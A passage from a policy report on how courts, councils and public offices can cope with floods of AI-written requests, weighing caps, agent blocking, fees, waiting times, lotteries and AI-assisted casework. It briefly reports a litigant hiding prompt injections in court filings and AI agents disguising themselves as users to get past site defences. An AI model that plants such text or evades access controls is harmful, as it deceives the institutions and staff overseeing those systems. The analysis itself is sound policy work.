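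Schmitz and colleagues give no figures for the effect of the address block that the authorities used instead. An address doesn't reliably identify one person because, as Chan and colleagues note, addresses can change and several users can share one. Blocking a university's address could shut out hundreds of students, and a determined sender could get around the block by switching to another connection.

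In October 2025, The Japan Times (2025) reported that comments in another consultation, on whether married couples should be able to keep separate surnames, had risen more than thirtyfold since the previous comment period. More than 90% were negative. Members of an expert panel noticed that many used the same awkward phrases, and a campaigner for separate surnames suspected coordination. If thousands of real people each sent one comment based on a shared template, neither a personal cap nor an address block would have stopped them.

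### Blocking, slowing down or separating agents

Many websites simply block AI. In July 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries more than 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers unless a site allows them. Crawlers are programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to train models. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) reports that over the following six months, nearly seven times as many sites blocked AI crawlers as blocked ordinary search crawlers.

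Blocking agents is quick and doesn't require a site to know anything about their users. But Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, describe an arms race in which developers soon find a way round each new defence. Some agents now work through the user's own logged-in browser, so a website can hardly distinguish the agent from the user. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep software out, are no longer reliable. A ban therefore works best against agents that openly identify themselves, which gives developers a reason to disguise their agents.

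Pattison and colleagues also object to general bans on principle, arguing that people entitled to use a service should normally be able to do so through an agent. They say a restriction should address a concrete risk, be the mildest measure that works, and do more good than harm. They accept server load as a valid reason, and platforms have told them that an agent can generate 20 times as much web traffic as a person. Under their test, a council whose online form was overloaded would have to try a rate limit before it banned agents.

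Pattison and colleagues do accept bans in some cases. In March 2026, an AI agent called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia and writing new articles. Volunteers noticed, the agent told them it was an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. One such agent does little harm, but hundreds could overwhelm the volunteers who check articles. They would also let some online spaces, such as support groups, stay open only to people.

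Bandara and colleagues want sites to rate-limit agents by default instead of blocking them. Each request would carry a label showing which agent sent it, what it was for, and whether the agent's user was anonymous or signed in. Anonymous personal agents would get limited free access, signed-in agents would have the same rights as their users, and sites would block only malicious behaviour. The proposal is untested and leaves each site to choose its own limits.

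Its weak point is the anonymous tier, because a hundred anonymous agents might belong to a hundred people or to one. The agent's operator would sign the label, much as email providers sign messages, but the signature wouldn't prove that the stated purpose is true. Pattison and colleagues suggest that an agent could prove that someone had authorised it without revealing who. If the proof also showed that each user was a different person, as proof-of-personhood systems are meant to do, the site could enforce a cap on anonymous users too.

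Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agents, such as an interface that only software uses. If a faulty agent flooded this channel, an office could close it and keep its ordinary website open for people. They suggest attracting agents to the channel by allowing more requests there than on the website.

This is hard to combine with the slower lane for agents that the queueing examples supported, because an agent that can pass as a person will use whichever entrance is faster. In 2025, Chan and colleagues warned that it could be urgent to get agents to use separate channels, because they might soon be able to use ordinary websites competently. According to Pattison and colleagues, agents could do so by the end of that year. An agent channel now has to offer something the website doesn't. For example, it could offer instant updates on a case, which would save agents from having to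 ask and take up no staff time.

### Urgent requests and long ones

Under a cap, a question about a missed bin collection counts the same as one about a stopped benefit. Suppose a tenant is allowed five requests a month, uses them all by the 20th, and then receives an eviction notice. They could lose their home if they have to wait until the 1st to ask for help. The council could exempt urgent requests, but every agent would then have a reason to call its request urgent, and someone would have to check those claims. It is safer to exempt requests about situations the council can confirm from its own records, such as a payment it has stopped or a deadline it has set.

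A personal cap also doesn't keep the total within what staff can handle. If a council serves 10,000 people and can answer 2,000 requests a month, a monthly cap of five per person still allows 50,000. To guarantee that it could cope, the council would have to limit everyone to one request every five months. Caps are therefore most useful against a few very heavy users, whom courts already restrict through individual orders.

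A cap on the number of requests doesn't limit their length. It could even make them longer, because an agent with only five requests left has a reason to put 20 questions into each.

Limiting the length of each comment leads people to send more of them. CNIC points out that Japan's consultation website accepts no more than 6,000 characters per comment, although the documents under consultation can run to hundreds of pages. Someone with a lot to say has to send several comments, and officials may then mistake them for a spammer. Adding a cap of five comments per person would limit everyone to 30,000 characters, including an expert who had found errors throughout the plan.

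Even both limits together wouldn't control the amount of work, because a one-line request for ten years of emails can take weeks to answer. The 40-hour limit in Australia's failed freedom-of-information bill would have addressed this directly, but officials would have had to estimate the hours first. An agent could also have split one large request into several that each fell below the limit.

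## Should institutions charge for requests?

A limit of five requests a month blocks a person's sixth, however important it is. A fee lets them send it if they think it is worth the money, but can keep out people who have a good claim and no savings. Britain and Ireland both introduced fees for requests that had been free and later scrapped most of those fees, so there is some evidence about who stops making requests when they have to pay.

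### Employment tribunals in Britain

Workers in Britain take disputes over pay, dismissal and discrimination to employment tribunals, which were free until July 2013. The government then introduced fees to move costs from taxpayers to users, deter weak claims and encourage early settlement. Taking a simple claim to a hearing cost £390, while unfair dismissal, equal pay and discrimination claims cost £1,200.

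Officials had assumed that claims would fall by 1–5% for every £100 charged. Even at 5%, the simple claims would have fallen by about 20% and the others by about 60%. Claims actually fell by 66–70% overall, according to the Supreme Court judgment reproduced in Employment Cases Update's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor [2017] UKSC 51* (2017). In its own review, the government estimated that a stronger economy would have reduced individual claims by only about 8%.

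Small claims fell more than large ones. Among successful race discrimination claims, the share with awards under £3,000 fell from 34% to 8%. Suppose an employer owes a worker £500, the worker has an 80% chance of winning, and bringing the claim costs £390 in fees. The tribunal could order the employer to refund the fees, so a winner could receive £890. But a government study from just before the fees found that only 49% of winners got their full award, even after enforcement action. If half of winners collect everything and the rest nothing, the claim is worth £356 on average, which is less than the fees.

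Salter and Bryden (2017, New Law Journal) say the statistics don't show the rise in success rates that would be expected if the fees had mainly removed weak claims. That isn't surprising, because the fee depended on the type of claim, not on its strength or value.

Fee waivers were supposed to protect people on low incomes. The government expected about 77% of claimants to get at least a partial waiver, but by 2016 only about 29% did. A couple with £3,000 in savings had to pay in full whatever their income, so a redundancy payment could make someone ineligible for a waiver when they wanted to challenge the redundancy. Officials could waive fees in exceptional circumstances, but they did so only 31 times in a year with 86,130 individual claims.

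In 2017 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the fees had been unlawful from the start, because they prevented access to justice. It held that a fee is unaffordable if people on low to middle incomes can pay it only by giving up an acceptable standard of living. Even an affordable fee may be unlawful if it makes a small claim pointless to bring.

The Court also rejected officials' economic case for the fees, which assumed that a tribunal claim benefits only the people involved. Employers have more reason to obey the law when workers can enforce it, which helps workers who never bring a claim. A corrective toll should account for this benefit as well as the delay each claim causes, so it could be much lower than one based on delay alone.

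The ruling doesn't forbid all court fees. The judges accepted the government's aims as legitimate, and compared the tribunal fees unfavourably with those for small claims in the County Court, which started at £50 for claims of up to £300 and rose with the amount claimed.

### Information requests in Ireland

In July 2003, Ireland began charging €15 for a freedom-of-information request, €75 for an internal review of a refusal and €150 for an appeal to the Information Commissioner. People asking for their own records paid nothing, and those with a medical card, which goes mainly to people on low incomes, paid less.

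O'Reilly, the Commissioner at the time, investigated the effect of the fees in *Review of the Operation of the Freedom of Information (Amendment) Act 2003* (2004). She found that overall use of the law had fallen by more than half and requests for non-personal information by 75%. Journalists' requests fell by 83% and businesses' by 53%. She compared the first quarters of 2003 and 2004, which largely avoided a temporary surge in requests from former residents of industrial schools seeking their records (The Irish Times, *Sharp fall in FoI requests since fees introduced*, 2004).

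Fees may not explain the whole fall. Parliament had also narrowed the right to information that April, for example by keeping cabinet records closed for ten years instead of five. Some journalists may have stopped asking because they expected a refusal.

Appeals fell more than requests did, which suggests that the appeal fees also deterred people. The Irish Times' *Freedom of Information requests fall 50% in 2004* reports that requests to public bodies fell by 32% that year, while appeals to the Commissioner's office fell by 61%. Of the eight jurisdictions O'Reilly compared, only Ireland charged for an internal review, in which a public body reconsiders its own decision.

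Ireland abolished its €15 request fee in October 2014 and cut the internal review fee to €30, according to a parliamentary answer (Oireachtas, 2021). The fees had raised little money. According to the same answer, the Department of Transport collected €1,151.82 in 2014, although the request fee applied for most of that year.

Requests rose by 38% in 2015, according to Irish Legal News' *Freedom of Information requests up by 38 per cent last year* (2016). Again, the law changed more than the fee. It also covered many more public bodies, according to A&L Goodbody's *Information Commissioner publishes Annual Report for 2014*. The next Commissioner, Peter Tyndall, complained that public bodies hadn't received enough resources to handle the extra demand. Requests reached 30,417 in 2016, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Annual Report of the Information Commissioner and Commissioner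 for Environmental Inforamtion* (2017), and 46,277 in 2025, according to the Office of the Information Commissioner's *Media Release*. That is growth of about 5% a year. The 11% increase in 2025 could be an early effect of AI, but one year is weak evidence.

### Australia's abandoned fee

Australia's failed freedom-of-information bill would have let the government charge for requests, probably around $50. People asking for their own records would have paid nothing, and the government would have had to offer waivers for financial hardship. Critics told the Senate committee that a $50 fee wouldn't stop a foreign government or a large company, but would add up for a small newspaper that makes dozens of requests a year.

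The exemption for personal records was fair, but it meant the fee would not have applied to most of the recent growth, which came from personal requests to the immigration department. Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 2*, from the committee's report, states that 74% of requests are for personal information. The other 26% came to about 11,300 requests in 2024–25. At $50 each, they would have raised about $565,000 if the fee had deterred nobody, a small sum compared with the more than a million hours public servants spent on requests the year before.

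A fee could still have discouraged automated requests, because even a small payment usually leaves a record of who paid. Queensland's information commissioner told the committee that the state's existing fee had been effective against the risks of anonymous applications.

The government dropped the bill in March 2026 because it didn't have the votes. According to SBS's *Government's controversial freedom of information reforms dropped after broad opposition*, Finance Minister Katy Gallagher said the government would bring reforms back to parliament, but it has not yet done so. The argument over money has meanwhile moved to legal costs. The Point's *‘Financial coercion’* reported in October that senators outside the main parties were pushing to stop the government using those costs to deter requests.

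### Five ways to charge three claimants

Suppose an office hears appeals, and AI has made them almost free to write. Three people or companies are thinking of appealing:

- A tenant has an 80% chance of recovering £800 in housing benefit. The appeal is worth £640 on average, but the tenant has only £40 to spare.
- A wealthy homeowner has a 5% chance of saving £2,000 in tax, so the appeal is worth £100.
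- A claims company could file 1,000 appeals, each with a 2% chance of earning it £500. Each is worth £10.

| Charge | Tenant | Homeowner | Claims company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of £50 | Can't pay | Appeals | Files none |
| First appeal free, £50 for each one after that | Appeals | Appeals | Files one |
| £120 deposit, returned to winners | Can't pay | Doesn't appeal | Files none |
| Loser pays £300 in costs | Appeals, if willing to risk the debt | Doesn't appeal | Files none, if it can't escape the bill |
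| £50 fee, waived for people on low incomes | Appeals, if the waiver comes through | Appeals | Files none in its own name |

The flat fee does worst here, because it stops the strongest claim and lets through a weak one. Raising it above £100 would stop the homeowner too, but the tenant would be even less able to pay it.

A deposit separates strong claims from weak ones better than a fee does, for the same reason that an attention bond separates friends from spammers. With a £120 deposit, the tenant would lose £24 on average and the homeowner £114, but the tenant would have to find the full £120 first. Waiving the deposit for people on low incomes would solve this, and in the example it would produce the best result, since only the tenant would appeal.

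The example assumes that people know their chances. If a chatbot tells the homeowner that the appeal has a 50% chance of success, the appeal will seem to be worth £1,000, and an expected loss of £60 on the deposit won't discourage them. People with weak cases may also be entitled to a hearing. The Supreme Court pointed out in the tribunal case that many people who lose had an arguable claim and a right to present it. An office could return the deposit to everyone whose appeal had a reasonable basis, but someone would then have to judge each losing appeal a second time.

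Making the loser pay has a similar effect without requiring money in advance. But it frightens people who can't afford to lose, even if they will probably win. The tenant has a one-in-five chance of owing £300. A claims company with no assets can ignore the risk, because nobody can collect from it. Employment tribunals normally order a losing party to pay costs only if it behaved unreasonably, so that workers aren't afraid to bring claims.

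Making the first appeal free and charging more for extra ones is easiest on ordinary people, since most will only ever make one. The difficulty is deciding whose appeals to count together. If a company files one appeal for each of 1,000 clients, and the office handling them counts by client, every appeal is free. The company can also use fee waivers to avoid paying, by recruiting clients who qualify for them.

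AI agents could make fee waivers work better than they did in the tribunals, because software that writes an appeal can also fill in the waiver form. But it can't help someone whose savings are just over the limit for a waiver.

None of these charges depends on length, although a long appeal takes more work. Patent offices have tried charging for length. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes how the European Patent Office charges for each page beyond the 35th and each claim (a numbered statement of what the patent covers) beyond the 15th. After it introduced its current type of charge for extra claims in 2008, applicants made fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Where offices charge for claims but hardly at all for pages, applications have been getting longer for two decades. An AI agent could rewrite a request in seconds, swapping items that carry a charge for ones that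 carry little or none.

### Paying with time

Naito proposes charging for complicated submissions in hours instead of money. The proposal is meant for institutions such as patent offices and scientific journals, where anyone can submit and a mistake can do serious harm. It works as follows:

1. Software counts features such as pages, claims and references, and compares each with the median for older submissions. It multiplies together the ratios that are above one. An application with twice the usual number of all three scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.
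2. A submission with a low score goes straight into the queue for review, as long as the submitter hasn't exceeded a personal limit.
3. For any other submission, the submitter must go to an office, show identification and wait. The base wait might be two hours, and a score eight times the threshold would require 16.
4. The submitter shows identification again and gets a passcode that admits one submission to the queue.

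Naito proposes making people wait in person to submit a request, and calls this congestion pricing, like a charge for driving into a busy city. An AI agent can hold a phone line for its user, but it can't sit in a waiting room with the user's passport, so someone who generates 100,000 long applications would have to wait 100,000 times. Naito prefers a wait to a fee because a fee high enough to matter to a rich submitter would exclude many others, whereas everyone has the same number of hours in a day.

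A two-hour wait screens the three claimants better than the £50 fee does. If the tenant's time is worth £12 an hour, waiting costs £24, and the appeal is still worthwhile. The claims company would have to pay someone at least £24 to wait for each appeal worth £10, so it files none. The homeowner, whose time is worth £40 an hour, still appeals, but would not if the wait were three hours.

Making people wait can't stop valuable filings. If a patent application is worth £10,000 to someone whose time costs £30 an hour, only a wait of more than 330 hours would deter them. The hours are also wasted, whereas an office can spend a fee on staff. A tenant who is disabled, lives far from the office or has no childcare could find it harder to spare two hours than £50. When American Social Security offices closed, the extra hassle stopped many eligible people from getting disability benefits.

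Naito accepts most of these objections and doesn't recommend the waiting room as it stands. The paper uses it to show that an office can make each extra submission burdensome without judging its content or charging a fee. As first steps, Naito suggests that journals and private platforms limit submissions per verified person and cap reviewers' hours.

### Lotteries and smaller rewards

An institution can also make extra effort pointless. The British Academy does this by awarding grants by lottery among applications above a cutoff. mySociety points out that the lottery also saves assessors from ranking applications that are all good enough. If 300 applications clear the cutoff for 100 grants, each has a one-in-three chance. An applicant could improve their odds by sending a second application, so a lottery needs a limit on applications per person.

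A lottery suits grants because nobody is entitled to a grant. Drawing lots for housing benefit would mean refusing money to people who are legally entitled to it. An overloaded office could still draw lots to decide whose case it hears first, as long as it hears every case eventually and nobody misses a deadline because of the draw. It would also need a separate queue for urgent cases. mySociety argues that any rationing should follow openly stated criteria that fit the purpose of the service. The ICO, for example, prioritises information complaints whose resolution would benefit the public.

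The software project curl took the simpler step of ending its reward for reporting security flaws. Volunteers maintain curl, a program that millions of devices use to transfer data, and the project had paid people who found flaws in it since 2019. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, complained of a stream of AI-written reports describing flaws that didn't exist. In mid-2025 he wrote that only about 5% of that year's reports had described real flaws, and the project stopped paying at the end of January 2026.

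If a report of a real flaw earns $1,000 and one report in 20 is correct, each report earns $50 on average, far more than it costs to have a chatbot write one. Removing the reward removes this incentive to send false reports. But a skilled researcher who spends a week finding a real flaw then isn't paid either, and may choose to work on something else.

A benefits office can't remove the reward for applying, because the reward is the benefit itself. But officials can sometimes cut the reward for sending many submissions. If a council ignores the number of comments in a consultation and looks only at new arguments, nobody gains by sending 3,000 versions of the same argument. Similarly, the Dutch government stopped firms from collecting fees on certain types of tax objection, but homeowners can still object themselves.

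### A price that only machines pay

Cloudflare, the network company that blocks AI crawlers by default, also lets websites charge them through "pay per crawl", which it began testing in July 2025. A site sets a price per page, and a crawler that requests a page without agreeing to pay gets error code 402, "Payment Required". The crawler can then repeat the request and accept the price. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the site. Crawlers identify themselves with a digital signature, so that one company can't run up another's bill.

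Cloudflare said in August 2025 that its customers were sending more than a billion 402 ("Payment Required") responses a day. Many sites are therefore asking crawlers to pay or using the code to turn them away. But the figure doesn't include how many crawlers pay, so we can't use it to judge whether the price works.

A public body could use the same method to charge agents for reading its website or checking on a case every few minutes, while keeping both free for people. The price would have to be tiny, and would matter only to software that makes thousands of requests. It wouldn't discourage an agent from filing an appeal, because a fraction of a penny is far less than a possible tax refund. An agent that works through its user's browser could also avoid the charge by passing as a person.

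### Who should pay?

The argument for charging is that users would then consider how their requests affect everyone else. It assumes that the amount people will pay reflects how much they need something. Yet the tenant's appeal is worth more than six times as much as the homeowner's, and a £50 fee stops only the tenant. The law also promises people hearings, official information and benefits whether or not they have money.

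Keeping requests free doesn't guarantee access. As Naito argues, an overloaded institution still rations its attention, through delay or careless decisions. If 1,000 speculative appeals from a claims company hold up a tenant's case for six months, the tenant may be evicted before anyone reads it. So the case for charging is strongest for companies that file in bulk for profit. They can afford the staff time they use, and a fee doesn't take away their clients' rights as long as the clients can still appeal for free themselves.

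Institutions could also charge the body whose mistake caused the appeal. In Scotland, most information appeals that reach a formal decision succeed at least in part. If a council had to pay the Commissioner's office £500 each time it lost, it would have a reason to get decisions right the first time, and the office could hire staff as its workload grew. But the council might give in to weak claims to avoid the cost of fighting them. Charging it only when it loses reduces this risk, but doesn't remove it when the outcome is uncertain.

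Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service lets consumers complain for free and charges financial firms a fee for most cases. Since April 2025, it has also charged claims companies and other professional representatives £250 for each case after their first ten in a year, and it refunds most of that if the complaint succeeds. A consumer who uses a chatbot to write a complaint still pays nothing.

Institutions could instead charge the companies that run AI agents. These companies are easier to find than millions of users, and they could reduce their bills by making agents check for a published answer before sending a request. But the charge would miss anyone who runs an open model at home, and would fall on people who use an agent because a disability makes forms or phone calls difficult. A company also cannot recover the money from customers on a free plan. If each housing appeal cost it £5, it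 might stop its free agent from filing them, and the tenant with £40 to spare would have to write the appeal alone.

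## Can institutions keep up by adding capacity and using AI themselves?

An institution can try to answer more requests instead of limiting them, and the extra capacity it needs may be modest. Rizzotti and Tomlinson (2026), in *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*, examined the British tribunals that hear appeals against government decisions. These tribunals had a record backlog of nearly 330,000 cases in early 2026. They estimate that 13% more capacity would have kept the backlog of social security appeals from growing since 2021–22. The estimate is 21% for appeals about special educational needs and 35% for immigration and asylum appeals.

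Tribunals could gain some of this capacity without AI by suspending fewer hearings on the day. They now suspend about 20–25% of social security and immigration hearings this way, up from 10–15% in 2010. Cutting the rate from 25% to 15% would let 85 out of 100 hearings go ahead instead of 75, a gain of 13%.

### What AI has sped up so far

Much of the work on a request comes before the decision. Somebody has to check that the form is complete, send it to the right team, read the file and find the relevant rules. AI can help with all of this, and a few institutions have measured how much it helps.

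In British asylum cases, interview transcripts can run to more than 50 pages. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that a tool for summarising them saved caseworkers 23 minutes per case, or 32% of the time they spent reviewing transcripts. In a separate trial, a tool for searching the department's guidance on conditions in other countries saved 37 minutes. Checks on a sample of decisions found no change in quality.

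Caseworkers recorded their own times, and the savings leave out the work of technical specialists, who had already checked every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The savings are also small compared with the time a whole case takes. If a case takes ten hours and the two tools together save one hour, a caseworker can handle 11% more cases.

The strongest evidence comes from Pakistan's trial courts. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 judges into three groups. The first got JudgeGPT, an AI assistant built on Pakistani law, and training to use it. The second got JudgeGPT but only a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT sent it about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for judges in the second group.

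In the median district, where about a fifth of judges had the assistant and the training, courts resolved 6.3% more cases than they would have without them. The share of cases appealed didn't rise. But if those judges produced the whole gain, they resolved about 30% more cases each, on average. That seems a lot for a tool they opened less than twice a week, so the true effect may be smaller. The results cover only about the first nine months, and it will take years to learn how many of these decisions higher courts overturn.

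Judges can find a tool useful even if it doesn't speed up their decisions. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that 89% of the judges who answered its final survey wanted to keep using its tools, mostly for revising and translating text. In tests, the tool that checks legal citations gave an invented answer. Midway through the trial, a Microsoft update changed how the tools behaved, and the team had to test them all again.

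### Decisions that people still have to make

Judges in the Québec trial couldn't use the tools to draft judgments or interpret the law. In *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the British minister Alex Norris confirmed that caseworkers can't use the summary tool to decide a claim. Even so, the two asylum tools may breach duties of procedural fairness, data protection and equality, according to a legal opinion reported by EIN, a website about immigration law. If courts agree, the tools, which save an hour per case, could give refused applicants a new ground for appeal.

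Schmitz and colleagues note that laws often prevent governments from automating decisions. Someone who loses a home, or the right to stay in a country, can reasonably expect a person to have weighed the evidence and to answer for the result. Having a person decide matters less when the decision follows from a fixed rule, such as an application deadline.

An office could also let software approve clear claims and send any that might be refused to an official. The software might still pay out on convincing forgeries, such as the AI-generated medical certificates that Brazilian officials have seen.

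As long as people make the decisions, the time they need to decide limits how much AI can speed up a case. Suppose a case takes 40 minutes to prepare and 20 to decide. If AI did all the preparation instantly, an official could decide three cases an hour instead of one. To go any faster, the official would have to spend less time thinking about each case.

Speeding up one stage can also move the queue to the next. According to the Home Office's *How many people are in the UK asylum system?* (2026), the number of people waiting for a first asylum decision fell from 175,457 in June 2023 to 40,168 in June 2026, partly because the department hired more caseworkers and they worked faster. But open asylum appeals rose from 6,319 in June 2022 to 87,450 in March 2026.

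Rizzotti and Tomlinson attribute about a third of the upward pressure on asylum appeals to faster first decisions, and the rest mainly to more people claiming asylum. The pressure from faster decisions should fade once the Home Office clears its old cases. The tribunal has also sped up, but not enough to keep up with new appeals. In the last quarter of 2025 it closed 33% more immigration and asylum appeals than a year earlier, while new appeals rose by 48%, according to EIN.

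### Faster answers bring more requests

In the earlier queueing example, a clerk can handle ten calls an hour, and people keep calling until the average time on the line reaches an hour, which happens at nine calls an hour. Suppose AI lets the clerk handle 20 calls an hour. If plenty of people still want to call, the average will climb back to an hour, this time at 19 calls an hour. The office answers more than twice as many calls, but the average time on the line is no shorter. Economists call these extra calls induced demand.

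Extra capacity helps more if the number of possible callers is limited. If only 12 people an hour ever want to call, all 12 now do so, and the average time on the line falls to seven and a half minutes. Extra capacity therefore shortens queues most reliably where each person can make only one claim, as with property valuations, and least reliably where an agent can always generate another question.

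Extra capacity can be useful even if the queue stays the same length. If the new callers are people who were owed money and had given up on getting through, the office is now paying people it should have paid before.

### When both sides use agents

An office can lose the time it saves on reading if people write more. If a tool cuts reading time by 32%, as one Home Office tool did, officials save no time once submissions are 47% longer. People have less reason to be brief if they expect software to read what they send.

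The office's agent can ask for clarification repeatedly, and the claimant's agent can reply within seconds. The two could exchange fifty messages without adding any facts, and an official would have to read them all or trust a summary. To prevent this, an office could allow one submission and one reply, and accept anything further only if it contains new evidence.

A submission may also contain text meant to sway an AI reader. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) describes a Connecticut judge who found such text hidden in a self-represented litigant's filing.

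### Making requests simpler or unnecessary

Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles disputes between workers and employers, is redesigning its services as its workload surges. Its *Changes to processes, systems and information* (2026) puts the likely growth at over 70% in three years and names generative AI as one of the pressures. The law firm HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* describes two of the changes. People looking for an application form on the Commission's website first answer questions about whether they are eligible, and one form now requires them to state what the employer allegedly did to break the law.

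A claim form with fixed questions and a length limit for each answer is faster to read than a long letter. But a chatbot can fill in a form as easily as it can write a letter, so the form will reduce the work per claim more than the number of claims. The form also needs room for unusual cases, because a limit that suits most people could cut out the fact that decides someone's claim.

Officials can save more time by handling similar cases together. In the courts of Fortaleza, Brazil, clerks prepare a document, such as a summons letter, after a judge's ruling. *AI and Judicial Productivity* (Pierri, Fontenele and Nunes, 2026) reports a test of software that groups similar rulings, so that a clerk can work out once what ten debt-collection cases need, then fill in the names and amounts for each.

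Clerks with the software produced about ten more documents a day than clerks without it, an increase of 37%. The court didn't assign the software at random, and it gave most of the urgent rulings to clerks without it, but adjusting for this hardly changed the result. Pierri and colleagues couldn't measure quality, and they warn that judges might become the next bottleneck. If the software groups rulings wrongly, it wastes a clerk's time but doesn't change who wins. The same mistake would be more serious if officials used the groupings to decide claims.

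Publishing answers where everyone can read them, as mySociety's WhatDoTheyKnow does, helps only if people look for them, and the Fair Work Commission's helpline gets many calls about information already on its website. mySociety also recommends collecting statistics on what people ask for, so that officials can fix a common problem instead of handling each complaint about it separately.

TNO suggests that governments could pay some benefits automatically to everyone who qualifies, so that people wouldn't need to apply. This would work for benefits that depend on facts the government already holds, such as age or income, but not for a disability benefit that requires an assessment. Governments would also have to budget for everyone entitled to a payment.

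### Getting the first decision right

Families in England can appeal to a tribunal if a council refuses support for a child with special educational needs or offers too little. According to Rizzotti and Tomlinson, the tribunal received 4,277 of these appeals in 2016–17 and 29,446 in 2025–26. In 2024–25, families won at least part of what they wanted in 99% of the cases that ended in a ruling or a concession by the council.

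Better first decisions could prevent many of these appeals and spare families months of waiting. But about 60% of the increase came from more families asking for support. And if councils refuse requests because they are short of money, a tool that helps them read applications won't change many of their decisions.

Reviewing decisions before they reach a tribunal can also reduce appeals, both by correcting mistakes and because some people stop after a refusal. People who disagree with a decision on personal independence payment, a British disability benefit, must ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider before they can appeal. In 2025–26 the department left 74% of the decisions it reviewed unchanged. Around 30–40% of all people who ask for a review are refused and don't appeal. Yet claimants won 65% of the appeals that tribunals decided.

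Some of the people who gave up probably had weak cases, but others might have won. This review therefore relies partly on people giving up, which agents don't do. If agents took every unchanged decision to a tribunal, appeals about this benefit would rise from about 87,000 a year to almost 200,000. The department could avoid much of that increase only by correcting more of its mistakes at the review or, better still, in the first decision.

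### Why restrictions tend to come first

Redesign is much slower than a fee or a cap, because it often requires several agencies to cooperate and the legislature to change the law. The Fair Work Commission plans to extend its new online case system in stages over several years and will run two systems in the meantime. It is withdrawing the paper versions of its main dismissal forms much sooner, except for people who need them for accessibility reasons.

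*New laws respond to FWC increased caseload* (Rose, 2026) describes a June 2026 bill that would let the Fair Work Commission decide some matters without a hearing and stop people who repeatedly bring baseless claims from bringing more. The Commission would also no longer have to decide whether a dismissal took place before certain claims can proceed. The law firm JWS (2026) objects that this would leave the courts to decide it instead. The change might therefore shorten the Commission's queue only by moving work to the courts.

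Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments identify their most exposed services and check which responses the law allows before a surge. Otherwise, restrictions may be the only response that works in time, and restrictions most deter people who are poorer or less used to computers.

Restricting access quickly can also make institutions less likely to redesign a service. Once a fee or cap has shortened the queue, the people it keeps out no longer appear in the figures, and a finance ministry has little reason to pay for a better service. Governments could give emergency restrictions an end date, so that officials have to justify renewing them.
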